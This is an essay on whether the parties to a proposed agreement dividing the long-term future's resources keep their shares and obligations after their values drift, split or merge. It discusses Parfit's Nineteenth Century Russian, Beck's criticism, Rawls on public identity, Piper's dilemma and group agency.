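# Whether the parties to a division of the future remain the same after their values change

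## The agreement, the parties and the ways values can change

A division of the future is an agreement that gives each of several value systems a share of the resources available over the long-term future. A value system is a view about what is worth having, doing or bringing about. It can be a religion, a political creed, a moral theory such as utilitarianism, or the looser mixture of attachments that most people live by. The resources are matter and energy. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. A party is whoever or whatever the signatories made the agreement for, and its share is the fraction of the resources the agreement assigns to it.

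No agreement to divide the future exists. The proposals come from philosophers and researchers who expect humanity to spread beyond Earth, expect people to go on disagreeing about what is good, and would rather see that disagreement end in a bargain than in a fight or a single winner. The parties would sign early but receive most of the resources much later, after a great deal of thinking about what is worth wanting. By then they may no longer value what they did when they signed, which raises the questions of whether they still hold their shares and whether the old terms still bind them.

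### Why divide the future at all

The small-scale version of the idea is moral trade, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defined in *Moral Trade* as trade "that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to Paul's cause if Paul gives up meat. Each makes what they consider a small sacrifice and gets something they care about much more. Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead, which they both like.

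Victoria and Paul can each end their deal at any time. If Paul comes to believe, three years in, that animals do count, he would avoid meat even without the deal. Victoria would then be paying for something she would get anyway, and she can stop. Ord calls the underlying difficulty counterfactual trust. Each side has to believe that the other would not have done the same thing without the deal. Long deals make this harder, because nobody can say what a person would have been doing decades later, and Ord thinks the problem is smallest over a short period, such as a year. A division of the future that covers galaxies would have to last far longer, and if any party could cancel it at will, the others would have little reason to sign.

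In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider moral trade on a cosmic scale. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that people would reach such a future by all coming to hold the correct moral view and wanting to act on it. They put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade, in which a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, arrives at the correct view, cares enough to act on it, and bargains with everyone else.

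In their illustration, a majority wants something like a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority gets the Milky Way, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Each side gets a future close to the best it could ask for, because one galaxy is enough for what the majority wants and the utilitarians do not mind which galaxies they have.

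The bargain is this good only because the two parties want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains where several parties each want as much as they can get, for competing uses. They also warn that threats could destroy most of the arrangement's value, as when one party promises to create what another most hates unless the other gives in. If the majority later concludes that more good lives are always better, however far away, it will have traded away nearly everything it has come to want. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay that arranges a similar division in shells around Earth, counts this among the ways the scheme could fail, since people with ordinary local values might come to want distant galaxies.

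Another argument rests on self-interest and doesn't require moral disagreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes the United States and China on the eve of very fast AI progress, each with a 50% chance of ending up able to take everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each state cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that its utility is their base-10 logarithm, winning has a utility of 4 and losing 0. The gamble then has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each side 5,000 units. The combined gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives just enough to make it indifferent to gambling. That is 9,800 units at even odds, but only 879 once one side is 99% likely to win.

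The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about utility. A state that valued resources in simple proportion to their amount would gain nothing from the even split, since a 50% chance of 10,000 is worth about 5,000 anyway. But parties that do dread losing everything have the most reason to sign while nobody knows who would win. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise picture the bargaining as mostly taking place before anyone has settled space widely, with the parties exchanging options and claims on resources that nobody has reached. So the people with the best reasons to sign are the early ones, who have reflected least.

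### How far reflection may carry people

Reflection here means a long process of argument, learning and experience through which people revise what they value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make vastly more of it possible. Each person could run billions of simulated deliberations with different starting points and methods, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. AI systems could raise arguments that no human would have found. People could also alter themselves. Some would stay much as they are, but others would enhance their bodies, or move their minds onto computers and then rewrite them.

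All this thinking should clear away factual mistakes and plain errors of reasoning, which may account for a good deal of moral disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would bring people together much beyond that. They argue that people agree today largely because the same means (health, money, freedom) serve very different ends, because people who dissent openly tend to suffer for it, and because hardly anyone has reflected very far. With more reflection their views could move apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but probably not after a hundred miles.

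In a footnote to the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill model each person's reflection as an independent random walk (a Brownian motion) on a plane, with everyone starting from the same point. The expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes a person ten times as far on average. The gap between two walkers has twice the variance of either walker's own displacement, so the expected distance between them is √2 times the expected distance of either from the start. In this model, people therefore move away from one another faster than they move away from their former selves.

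The model more or less assumes its conclusion, though, because its independent steps rule out good arguments that move everyone in the same direction. Such arguments ought to turn up if some moral views really are better supported than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe reflection only as "at least partially" random, and they take seriously the possibility that humans, AIs and even aliens would converge. A signatory does not know whether values will converge, so it has to plan for both possibilities.

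Not everyone would go through this kind of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find it senseless, expect it to leave them unchanged, or see their idealised self as an alien creature. Some would accept only a guarded kind of reflection that could never question a starting commitment, such as a religion or the priority of biological humans. One party to a division might therefore be unrecognisable after a thousand years while another still held its original values. For people who do complete the process, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the final self to be "extraordinarily different" from the one that began. They suggest that trusting other people's reflection to end up near your own is like a six-year-old's confidence in having found a best friend for life.

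### Drift, split and merger

Suppose three parties sign an agreement that gives A 50% of the resources, B 30% and C 20%. At the signing, the members within each party broadly agree about what they value.

Drift is gradual change in a party's values, whatever its cause. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until 1890. That year, under intense pressure from the US federal government, its president Wilford Woodruff announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this case to show how outward conformity can become sincere belief. Few people would call that reflection, but it is still drift, and an agreement meant to respect only thoughtful changes of mind would need some way to distinguish them from changes like this one.

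A split is one party's values developing into two or more incompatible sets. Suppose everyone in B believes at the signing that pleasure is the only good. Later, half of them conclude that one kind of experience is the finest pleasure, and the other half settle on a different kind. A galaxy devoted to one kind can't also be devoted to the other. Groups have also split in more ordinary ways. Philip Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, uses the term "differential value change" for cases where groups within a society change their values in substantially different ways. The sexual revolution in the United States is usually described as a shift from chastity and fidelity to sexual freedom, but many African Americans and evangelicals went through quite different shifts.

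In a merger, two or more parties come to hold, or agree to act on, one set of values. The forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) summarised the Forethought paper on early deals. One reader replied that the United States and China should build a single superintelligent AI together, after agreeing on some core moral precepts or on a process of moral reflection for it to follow. Another reader called this a "values handshake". For the merger to go through, each country would only have to prefer the joint project to its own separate one, which it could do without changing its values.

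A party's values can also drift without anyone changing their mind. Nickel describes emergent value change, in which people, often young ones, adopt values for some new activity without giving up anything they valued before. The example is a teenager in 1990s Sacramento who goes online and comes to value open access. If a party's younger members keep doing this, its values could end up very different from those it began with, and could include strong convictions about matters the signatories had never heard of.

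In all these cases people change, but a value system taken as a set of claims cannot. "Pleasure is the only good" will be the same claim in a million years, and someone who amends it has adopted a different claim. Nickel notes that the account concerns which values people hold and does not imply that the values themselves alter. A tradition such as a church or a school of thought, however, can teach one doctrine now and its opposite later and still count, at least by its own standards, as the same tradition. An agreement that grants B's 30% "to utilitarianism" therefore names a beneficiary that cannot drift but also cannot sign, collect or spend anything. Some person or institution whose values can drift has to act for it.

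*Stratified Utopia* counts a value system's views about its own revision as part of the system, which makes it harder to tell whether a party's values have changed. Suppose B's values at the signing include an instruction to revise everything in the light of better arguments. The revised values could be a departure from the original ones or an application of them. The text of the values does not settle which. It also depends on what the other parties were agreeing to when they granted B its share.

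### Who holds the share, and whom the terms bind

A successor is a later person, group or view said to take the place of an original party. The entitlement question is whether a successor is entitled to the share agreed for that party. The authority question is whether the terms that the party accepted bind the successor. People easily confuse the two questions because, in an ordinary contract, whoever receives the benefits usually also has obligations.

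A party could keep its share of the future without remaining bound by the agreement's terms, or lose its share and still be bound. Suppose B promised, as part of the deal, never to run simulated minds in its galaxies, but B's descendants see nothing wrong with simulated minds. One could hold that they inherit the galaxies but that the promise has lapsed, because none of them shares the conviction it rested on. Now suppose C promised to send no armed probes into its neighbours' regions, then gave up all the values its 20% was meant to serve. One could hold that the 20% now belongs to somebody else, but that C's people, who still exist and still have probes, remain bound not to attack. Similarly, an employee who quits often forfeits unvested stock but must still keep the firm's secrets.

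Much of the practical thinking so far concerns the terms of the agreement. Forethought suggests that a deal between great powers might cover only the first twenty years or so, partly because each side may be unsure how its values and decision-making will change. It also suggests clauses that would let a later AI system void a deal that was ill-conceived from the start. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to finm, wondered about going further by fixing only general principles of exchange, which wiser actors would interpret later. Flexible terms would spare successors many bad promises, but they would not settle who the successors are.

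There are four main candidates for a rule about who holds a share:

1. Fixed-values rule: the share belongs to the values as they stood at the agreement and must serve them.
2. Membership rule: the share belongs to the people who held the values, and to their heirs, whatever they come to value.
3. Succession rule: the share belongs to a continuing institution or tradition that may change its values by its own procedures.
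4. Idealised-values rule: the share belongs to the values the party would hold after reflection of a specified kind.

If someone had granted the Mormons a share in 1880, the choice of rule would have mattered within twenty years. The fixed-values rule would have required the share to keep supporting plural marriage, however few Mormons still wanted it. The membership rule would have given the share to the believers of 1880 and their descendants, including any who had left the church. The succession rule would have left it with the church, because that church changes doctrine through revelation to its president. It is unclear what the idealised-values rule would have required, because someone would have had to work out what the Mormons of 1880 would have concluded after long reflection without pressure from the federal government.

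Existing proposals tend towards one of these rules without arguing for it. Forethought imagines the United States giving every citizen an equal "star credit", a tradeable claim on a fraction of the stars, which fits the membership rule. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* responds to a 2026 scenario in which people own and sell galaxies. It proposes making each person's share impossible to sell, and in the discussion its author suggests counting a person's clones as the same holder, so that nobody could gain extra shares by copying themselves. This also fits the membership rule, and is a first attempt at handling splits. A deal between the United States and China looks more like the succession rule, since a state outlasts its governments and their opinions. *Stratified Utopia* is closer to fixed values, but concedes that satisfying ordinary values as they stand might thwart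 what those values would become under idealisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest to the idealised-values rule. They observe that nobody yet knows what they would value after reflection, so people might commit to a reflective process more readily now than after seeing where it leads.

All of this assumes that claims on galaxies will hold. *On Owning Galaxies* dismisses the expectation that property rights will survive superintelligence as a failure of imagination. *Stratified Utopia* guesses that a division, once made, would have a 30% chance of persisting. It doubts that one would persist partly because a party whose wants change may try to seize what it now wants. Preventing that requires enforcement, and at these distances the enforcer has to travel with the settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers one such scheme, in which every probe sent to another star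 carries an AI that stops the colonists from seizing resources "that belong to others". Somebody would have to tell that AI, before launch, who will count as the others once A, B and C have changed their values, split or merged.

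## Arguments from identity: whether a change of values ends the party

Suppose that B signed for 30% of the future, and that when it claims its share ten thousand years later, it wants almost nothing that it wanted at the signing. A and C might answer that B no longer exists. Philosophers have long argued about whether a person can cease to exist in roughly this way, through a psychological change that the body survives. Their arguments are about people and need some adjustment to apply to parties.

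### Connectedness and continuity

Most people assume that any future person must be either them or somebody else, with nothing in between. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) called this the Simple View. It treats personal identity as a further fact, separate from all the facts about someone's body and mind, which holds completely or not at all. On what Parfit called the Complex View, identity consists in bodily and psychological relations that hold to different degrees. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) defended the Complex View at length under the name of reductionism. On this account, a person's existence just involves the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and deeds. Hardly anyone finds it strange to say, similarly, that the existence of France just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on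 its territory.

Parfit distinguishes two relations that people often confuse, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between someone at one time and at another, such as a memory of an experience, an intention and the later act that carries it out, or a lasting character trait. There can be many links or few, so connectedness comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong links. A woman of sixty may have no direct memory link to a certain day when she was twenty. But if on every day in between she remembered the day before, she still has continuity of memory with herself on that day.

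If the woman is the same person as the student, and the student is the same person as the girl, then the woman is the same person as the girl. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, because the woman can have strong links to the student, and the student to the girl, while the woman has hardly any to the girl. So continuity is the better candidate for what makes a whole life one person's life, although a long enough chain of strong links can join two people who share almost no values. Parfit adds the condition that nobody else stands in the same relation to the earlier person, which matters when a party splits.

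B might replace 5% of its values each century, dropping old and new ones at the same rate and never returning to one it has dropped. The fraction of its original values left after *n* centuries would then be 0.95 to the power *n*, which is less than half after 14 centuries, about 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. Yet each century's B would share 95% of its values with the previous century's B, so if a strong link requires half, every link in the chain is strong by a wide margin. By the standard of continuity, the B that exists after ten thousand years is therefore the B that signed, whereas by the standard of connectedness, the B that signed gradually ceased to exist long before then.

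Continuity of values is an odd test of who holds a share, because B would pass if it drifted into new values over ten thousand years without noticing, but fail if an excellent argument led it to the same values in one year.

Connectedness fades by degrees, so it gives no date on which the party ended. Parfit thinks a commitment can weaken along with connectedness, which makes some sense for promises. If shares shrank in the same way, after five thousand years B would have about 8% of its 30%, or 2.3% of the total. It is hard to see who would have a claim to the rest.

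Parfit concluded that what matters for people, rather than identity, is "Relation R", which he defines as connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. The "and/or" does no harm in an ordinary life, where the two relations mostly go together. But a party that lasts ten thousand years could keep continuity and lose connectedness. The other parties would then need to know whether continuity alone is enough, and the definition leaves that open.

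Reductionism also implies that there may be no fact for them to find. Parfit imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start to meet again under the same name and rules. A rule about reconvening would settle whether it is the same club. If there was no such rule, and neither the law nor the people involved supply an answer, Parfit thinks there isn't one. Anyone who knows who met, when, and under what rules knows everything that happened, so he calls the question empty. People can still decide to call it the same club, but then they are choosing a description.

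If "Is this still B?" is empty in the same way, a tribunal could know every detail of B's history and still have to award the galaxies on some other basis, such as what the signatories meant by "B". Like the club, the signatories can write a rule for this into their agreement before anyone's values change.

### The Nineteenth Century Russian

Parfit's example of a change of values within one life is unusually close to a division of the future, because it also involves property that the owner will receive only years later. A young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. "I regard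 my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking for her consent is only a corrupted later self. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

Ordinarily, the husband's request would release his wife from her promise. Most people believe that whoever receives a promise can waive it, whatever its content. Parfit compares the case to that of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Clouded judgment can be an exception, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him. But Parfit stipulates that the wife does not think her husband's judgment is clouded and that she shares the ordinary view of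 promises. She can therefore refuse him only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise.

Parfit thinks the wife may plausibly believe that the young man she loved and married is gone, and that nobody left alive can release her from her promise to him, just as nobody could release her from a promise to a dead friend to help his children. He doesn't think that anyone can escape a commitment just by announcing a new self. A man who robbed a bank this morning would convince nobody by saying that only his past self did it. But to the wife, "two successive selves" seems a truer description of her husband's life than "the same person", not just a convenient one.

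In a division of the future, the signatories correspond to the young Russian, their shares to his estates, and whoever enforces the agreement to his wife. The enforcer might be the AI that Forethought would put on every probe. If the wife is right to refuse, the enforcer should keep spending B's 30% on what B valued at the signing, whatever B's descendants say. This is the fixed-values rule, and the Russian's case is the best support for it in these debates about personal identity.

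The case is more attractive because the peasants are alive, need the land, and gain when she keeps her word. If the young man had instead asked her to run the estates for ever as a monument to a doctrine that everyone has since abandoned, fewer people would admire her refusal. The fixed-values rule could easily produce cases like that.

Parfit also noticed that a change of self affects the maker of a promise differently from its recipient. A person can ask for a promise in the form "I shall help you, and all of your later selves", and then no change in the recipient undermines it. But a maker who promises on behalf of "I, and all my later selves" invites the objection that people can bind only their present selves. For a division, this suggests that a party's later selves can keep its entitlements without being bound by its promises. A and C could promise 30% to B and all its later selves,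 while B's own promise not to run simulated minds would lose its force as B changed. But A and C will change too, and unless the resources have already changed hands, B's later selves may find that the later A and C owe them nothing.

Parfit claimed only that reductionism makes such conclusions more plausible. He also considered the extreme claim that, if reductionism is true, nobody is ever bound by a past commitment. He thought people could reasonably defend or deny this claim.

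### Beck's criticism

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) accepts Parfit's account of promising for the sake of argument and tries to show that the wife's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Parfit needs the principle that only the self who received a promise can release its maker. But that principle comes with another, that one self cannot bind a different self. The young man breaks this second principle when he signs away land that his later self will inherit. If the two are different selves, the young one may give away only what would come to him, and the question of revoking the document never arises.

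Parfit's story doesn't give exact dates. The estates come "in several years" and the request comes in middle age, so the young socialist may still exist when he inherits the land, in which case he gives away what is his own. A division of the future can't be defended this way, because most of the resources arrive long after the signatories' values have changed. Beck's objection is therefore stronger against the division than against the Russians.

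This argument helps the successor less than it seems to. The middle-aged man inherits because he is the person who was once that young man. If he says the document doesn't bind him because he is now a different person, he has to explain why he should still inherit. Likewise, if B's successors say they are a new party and so owe nothing under the old terms, they need some ground other than identity for collecting the old share. Binding people is also different from leaving them less. A father who gives his fortune away makes his children poorer, but he promises nothing on their behalf. So the principle that nobody can bind another self counts more clearly against a ban on simulated minds than against a limit on what successors receive.

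Beck then turns to the wife. Some twenty years pass between the promise and the request, and Parfit admits that he remembers very little of his own life twenty years before he wrote his book. If twenty years can turn the husband into a new self, they can do the same to the wife, and her new self never promised anything. Beck takes this to a comic conclusion. The marriage was also a promise, so if the wife is a new self, she is no longer married to the Russian. Even if she hasn't changed, her husband's change of self amounts to his death, which makes her his widow. In both cases, she isn't the wife whose consent the document requires.

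Parfit can answer part of this. He stipulates that one person changes much more than the other, and says such cases would be rare. He could add that marriage law follows persons rather than selves. But the signatories to a division can't stipulate that only one of them will change. If A and C treat B's change of values as B's death, they have to apply the same test to themselves, and after ten thousand years perhaps none of the original parties would pass it.

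Beck's most damaging point is that the young man keeps his memories, many of his habits and projects, and much of his character when he loses his socialism. His wife made her promise to the whole man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". So if some of her obligation survives, some of his power to release her survives too, and Beck thinks no one can say whether they cancel out. This looks right by Parfit's own measure, because the husband has lost one important psychological connection to the young man out of many. That loss amounts to a death only if we accept the young man's declaration that his ideals were essential to him.

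How far Beck's point applies to a party depends on what kind of thing the party is. It applies fully to a church or a state, whose members, archives, habits and unfinished projects connect it to its past even after its doctrine changes. But if the agreement gave the share to a value system as such, nothing connects the party to its past once those values are lost, and the young man's declaration is true.

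Daniel Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, objects to the whole approach by appealing to the purpose of promises. People ask for promises because they expect one another to change. A promise that had full force only while its maker's psychology stayed the same would be useless, since the maker would already be willing to do what was promised. In Palmer's example, a wealthy investor saves a despairing artist from suicide and makes his career, asking only that the artist help him if he ever needs it. Years later the artist is rich and the investor is living on the street. Both have changed so much that, on Parfit's account, the artist could say that neither party to the promise still exists. Palmer thinks refusing to help would be repugnant. He finds reductionism mostly convincing as a theory of what people are, but thinks people have practical reasons to treat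 whole persons as the bearers of commitments.

Like a promise, a division is meant to hold through changes the signatories can't foresee. But they can't tell from Palmer's argument which unit to use. Someone who signs for the sake of their family might want the share to follow the family through any change of belief. Someone who signs for the sake of a cause would be signing for nothing if the share could follow people who had abandoned the cause. "It must last, or there is no point" therefore supports the membership rule for the first signatory and the fixed-values rule for the second.

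### Rawls on public identity and lines of claims

The political philosopher John Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, reached the opposite conclusion about converts. He sought principles of justice that the citizens of a democracy could share despite disagreeing deeply about religion and morality. He called a person's view of what is worth having in life a conception of the good, and held that citizens are free partly because they can revise theirs. Their public identity, he wrote, is "not affected by changes over time in their conception of the good."

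Rawls's example is Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until his conversion on the road to Damascus and then became Paul the Apostle. His friends might say that he was no longer the same person. Rawls doesn't object, because deep convictions and attachments make up what he calls a person's nonpublic identity. But as a matter of basic law, Paul still owns what Saul owned and has the same basic rights and duties.

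If each citizen held a credit for a fraction of the stars, as in Forethought's proposal, Rawls's view would directly support the membership rule. Citizens would keep their credits however often their values changed, but they would not get larger credits if their new values required more. Rawls expects citizens to take responsibility for their ends and adjust them to what they can reasonably expect to have, and he denies that wanting something intensely gives a claim more weight. The majority that settled for the Milky Way would still be bound by that choice if it later came to want every other galaxy.

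A convert may lose a share that belongs to a value system. Rawls lets converts keep their earlier claims, except those connected with their former religion. Paul keeps Saul's house, but he would not keep a post that Saul held as a Pharisee. In a division among value systems, every share resembles that post, because a party received it for holding certain values. Rawls says that societies in which basic rights depend on religious affiliation have a different political conception of the person, and a division among value systems could easily produce such a society. The verdict on Saul and Paul therefore applies only if the signatories meant the shares for people and used value systems just as a convenient way to group those people.

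In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose in an imagined situation called the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own characteristics, their place in society or their conceptions of the good. Rawls wanted the principles to be fair to later generations too, so he described the parties as representing continuing lines of claims. Each party is a kind of deputy for a lasting moral agent or institution, much as the head of a family looks after the interests of its descendants.

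A line of claims can pass from holder to holder whatever the holders believe. If it runs through families, it fits the membership rule, and if it runs through institutions, it fits the succession rule. It doesn't easily fit the fixed-values rule, because the deputies in the original position don't know what values the people they represent will hold, and so can't tie the claims to particular values. But signatories to a division know their present values, and the best bargains depend on this knowledge. The original position is also imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agreement in it binds nobody to duties they don't already have, and serves only to work out what people's convictions about justice imply. Lines of claims can identify whom a signatory represents, but they don't give the signatory power over those people.

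### Piper's dilemma

Adrian Piper (1987), in *Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice*, asked whether the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance are the same people who later live under the principles they choose. Piper found evidence in Rawls's writings for both answers, and problems with both. Piper calls the view that they are the same people the continuity thesis. It holds that the parties are mature people who know they will live in the resulting society, that the original position is an event in their lives like any other, and that they carry their pasts through it and look ahead to what comes afterwards.

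If the thesis is true, each party must consider what it may turn out to be when the veil lifts. One may be a committed socialist in a society that rewards wealth, and another a member of a ruling class who is about to lose everything that gave life meaning. Rawls's parties choose principles to advance their own ends, whatever those are. But the principles may frustrate those ends, so a party might do better to refuse any agreement and accept the risks of society as it was. Rawls later gave the parties an overriding interest in justice. Piper replies that this secures their choice of just principles by assuming that they already want to choose them.

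If a change of values ends a party, the parties don't expect to survive the choice. They choose principles as though for themselves, but they are really choosing for the people those principles will help to form. They needn't fear frustration, because their earlier selves won't return. But then nobody can justify the principles as a good bargain for the people who made it, so the justification has to come from readers who find the ideal attractive.

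Signatories to a division face a version of this dilemma. Unlike Rawls's parties, they know what their values are, but those values may change. If they regard their successors as themselves, they have to worry that the deal will frustrate what they come to want, as it would for that majority in the Milky Way. If they regard their successors as other people, they are bargaining on behalf of strangers, and it is unclear why those strangers should honour terms they never accepted.

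The worry about frustration is weaker here than in Rawls's theory. Piper's reluctant party can fall back on an existing society that may suit it well. If the two states in Forethought's example refuse to agree, they must gamble on winning everything, and each values that gamble much less than an even split. Resources serve most purposes, so a state that can't predict its values still has reason to take its half, as long as it expects its later values also to place great weight on not losing everything. This favours agreeing on how much each side gets and leaving successors free to choose how to use it. It gives little support to detailed terms, which are much more likely to clash with later values.

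The worry about strangers remains, but Piper complicates it by observing that people who expect to change completely need not be indifferent to the prospect. Someone who expects to be a different person in five years may dread the change, and may care more about survival because it is under threat. Signatories who expect their values to drift a lot could therefore press hardest for a fixed-values clause.

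### The objection from Parfit and Rawls's reply

Rawls's claims about citizens would be hard to defend if they depended on the Simple View. Leite and Carvalho (2023), in *A objeção do self parfitiano na guinada política de John Rawls*, trace a long dispute about whether they do. In 1971 Rawls complained that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Parfit replied in 1973 that on the Complex View this distinction is less deep than it seems, which makes it more reasonable to add up benefits and burdens without much regard for whose they are. In 1975 Rawls reversed the argument, writing that no degree of connectedness is natural or fixed and that how connected people's lives are depends partly on their society's moral ideas.

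In 1979 Samuel Scheffler pointed out that if people's connectedness varies with their society, the parties in the original position can't assume that they will have long-term plans to protect. Protecting such plans was a main reason for rejecting utilitarianism. Leite and Carvalho, following Paul Weithman, think Scheffler's criticism exposed a deeper problem with Rawls's argument that a just society would be stable because its citizens would want to unify their lives under a sense of justice. A free society will include some citizens who think of themselves as Parfit does, as a series of loosely connected selves, and they may not want to unify their lives in this way.

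Rawls eventually replied that his conception of the person is political, not metaphysical. He describes citizens in order to reach a working agreement, and takes no position on what a person really is. Leite and Carvalho give the example of a woman called Maria, who may sincerely regard herself as only more or less the Maria of twenty years ago and still be the same citizen, with the same rights. The reply succeeds against the charge that Rawls relies on a false theory of the self, because property and voting need only a public rule about who counts as the same owner or voter.

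Rawls is also closer to Parfit than their verdicts suggest. A rule can make Parfit's later club the same club as the earlier one, and a democracy has a rule that makes Paul the same citizen he was as Saul, before his conversion. Neither philosopher needs a hidden fact to support the rule. They differ over what to do when people care about something the rule ignores, as the Russian's wife does.

But Rawls takes his rule from ideas that the citizens of a constitutional democracy already share, and he leaves open whether it suits other kinds of society. The parties to a division might be rival states, or religions with incompatible ideas of what a person is, and their differences might grow after the division. Because they can't rely on a shared public culture to settle who Maria is, they would have to agree on a rule and keep records that they all accept.

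### From persons to groups

Parfit explained persons by comparing them with nations, so his argument ought to transfer to groups fairly easily. On his account, a nation's survival just involves continuities such as those of a people and a political system. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but someone who knows how far each continuity weakened has nothing further to learn about whether it did. Historians divide English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial periods when it helps, and nobody takes these to be three different countries. People resist reductionism about persons mainly because they feel that "Will it be me?" must have an answer, but few feel this way about nations.

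Still, groups differ from persons in ways that affect both the entitlement question and the authority question. One man lives through the change from Saul to Paul, but when a party changes over ten thousand years, its later members are mostly other people, unless lives become very long. This is true even on the Simple View. Parfit notes that most people think children are neither bound by their parents' commitments nor responsible for everything their parents did. He uses this to suggest that later selves might be free of earlier selves' promises, but the point applies to later generations without any theory of the self. Rawls's rule about converts protects a claim only while the citizen lives. After that, the claim needs a rule of inheritance, which lines of claims were meant to provide.

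A group can also lose one kind of continuity and keep the others more easily than a person can, because a person's memories, habits and convictions all depend on one brain. When the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, its teaching on marriage changed, but its members, offices and way of settling doctrine carried on. Reductionism doesn't determine which of these continuities counts.

Work on group agency gives some reason to choose the procedure. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), start from a puzzle about voting. Suppose that B has three trustees who must decide whether to ban simulated minds:

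| | Can simulated minds suffer? | If they can, should B ban them? | Should B ban them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each trustee's are consistent. To act as one agent, B needs a procedure that sometimes overrides a majority. It might let the votes on the first two columns settle the third, in which case B bans simulated minds although two of its three trustees oppose the ban. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't be a simple tally of its members' attitudes on each point. If so, what B values depends partly on how it decides and on which of its earlier judgments it treats as settled. It makes sense to think that B's identity over time depends on the same things, which favours the succession rule.

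Many parties have no such procedure. A church or a state can reach a decision as a body, but "everyone who thinks that pleasure is the only good" cannot, so that group is not an agent that could persist. Its share has to follow either the people, under the membership rule, or the doctrine, under the fixed-values rule. A procedure can also be a weak basis for identity. If outsiders took over B's trusteeships through properly conducted votes and turned its galaxies to the opposite purpose, they would count as B under the succession rule.

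None of these views does much to support the idealised-values rule, because that rule depends on how a party came to change. Parfit thinks that Relation R matters whatever causes it. If so, believers who gave up a doctrine under federal pressure could be as connected to their past as believers who gave one up after centuries of free argument. He was more cautious about punishment, where he allowed that most arguments would depend on the nature and cause of a change of character. Rawls's public identity doesn't depend on causes either, since Paul would keep Saul's property even if a blow to the head had converted him. To justify treating careful reflection differently, a defender of the rule has to argue that reflection brings out something the party already wanted.

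## Arguments from idealised values: whether reflection reveals what a party already wanted

Suppose that B reflects for ten thousand years and ends up with values its founders would barely recognise. Its members could admit this and still claim the 30%. They could argue that the founders wanted whatever was really worth wanting but had only a rough idea of what that was, and that reflection has now revealed it. On this view, the reflective successor is the original party with a better understanding of what it wanted, so the share was always its own. The view has some intuitive support, since experiments suggest that people tend to regard someone who improves as still the same person. But its defenders must explain how people can already want something they have never heard of, or would refuse if offered it.

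### Ideal advisors

Ideal-advisor theories offer such an account, defining what is good for a person as what a better-informed version of that person would want for them. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings. Lonnie's good depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, not on what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, since Lonnie badly needs information that Lonnie-Plus already has. Lonnie-Plus would choose clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even if he doesn't like the idea of drinking them.

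The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, including his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because Lonnie-Plus would choose them. The same facts explain Lonnie-Plus's choice, and they hold now, whether or not anyone ever works out what he would say. This considerably helps the reflective successor's case, because if facts about B at the signing already determined what was good for B, ten thousand years of reflection could simply discover it.

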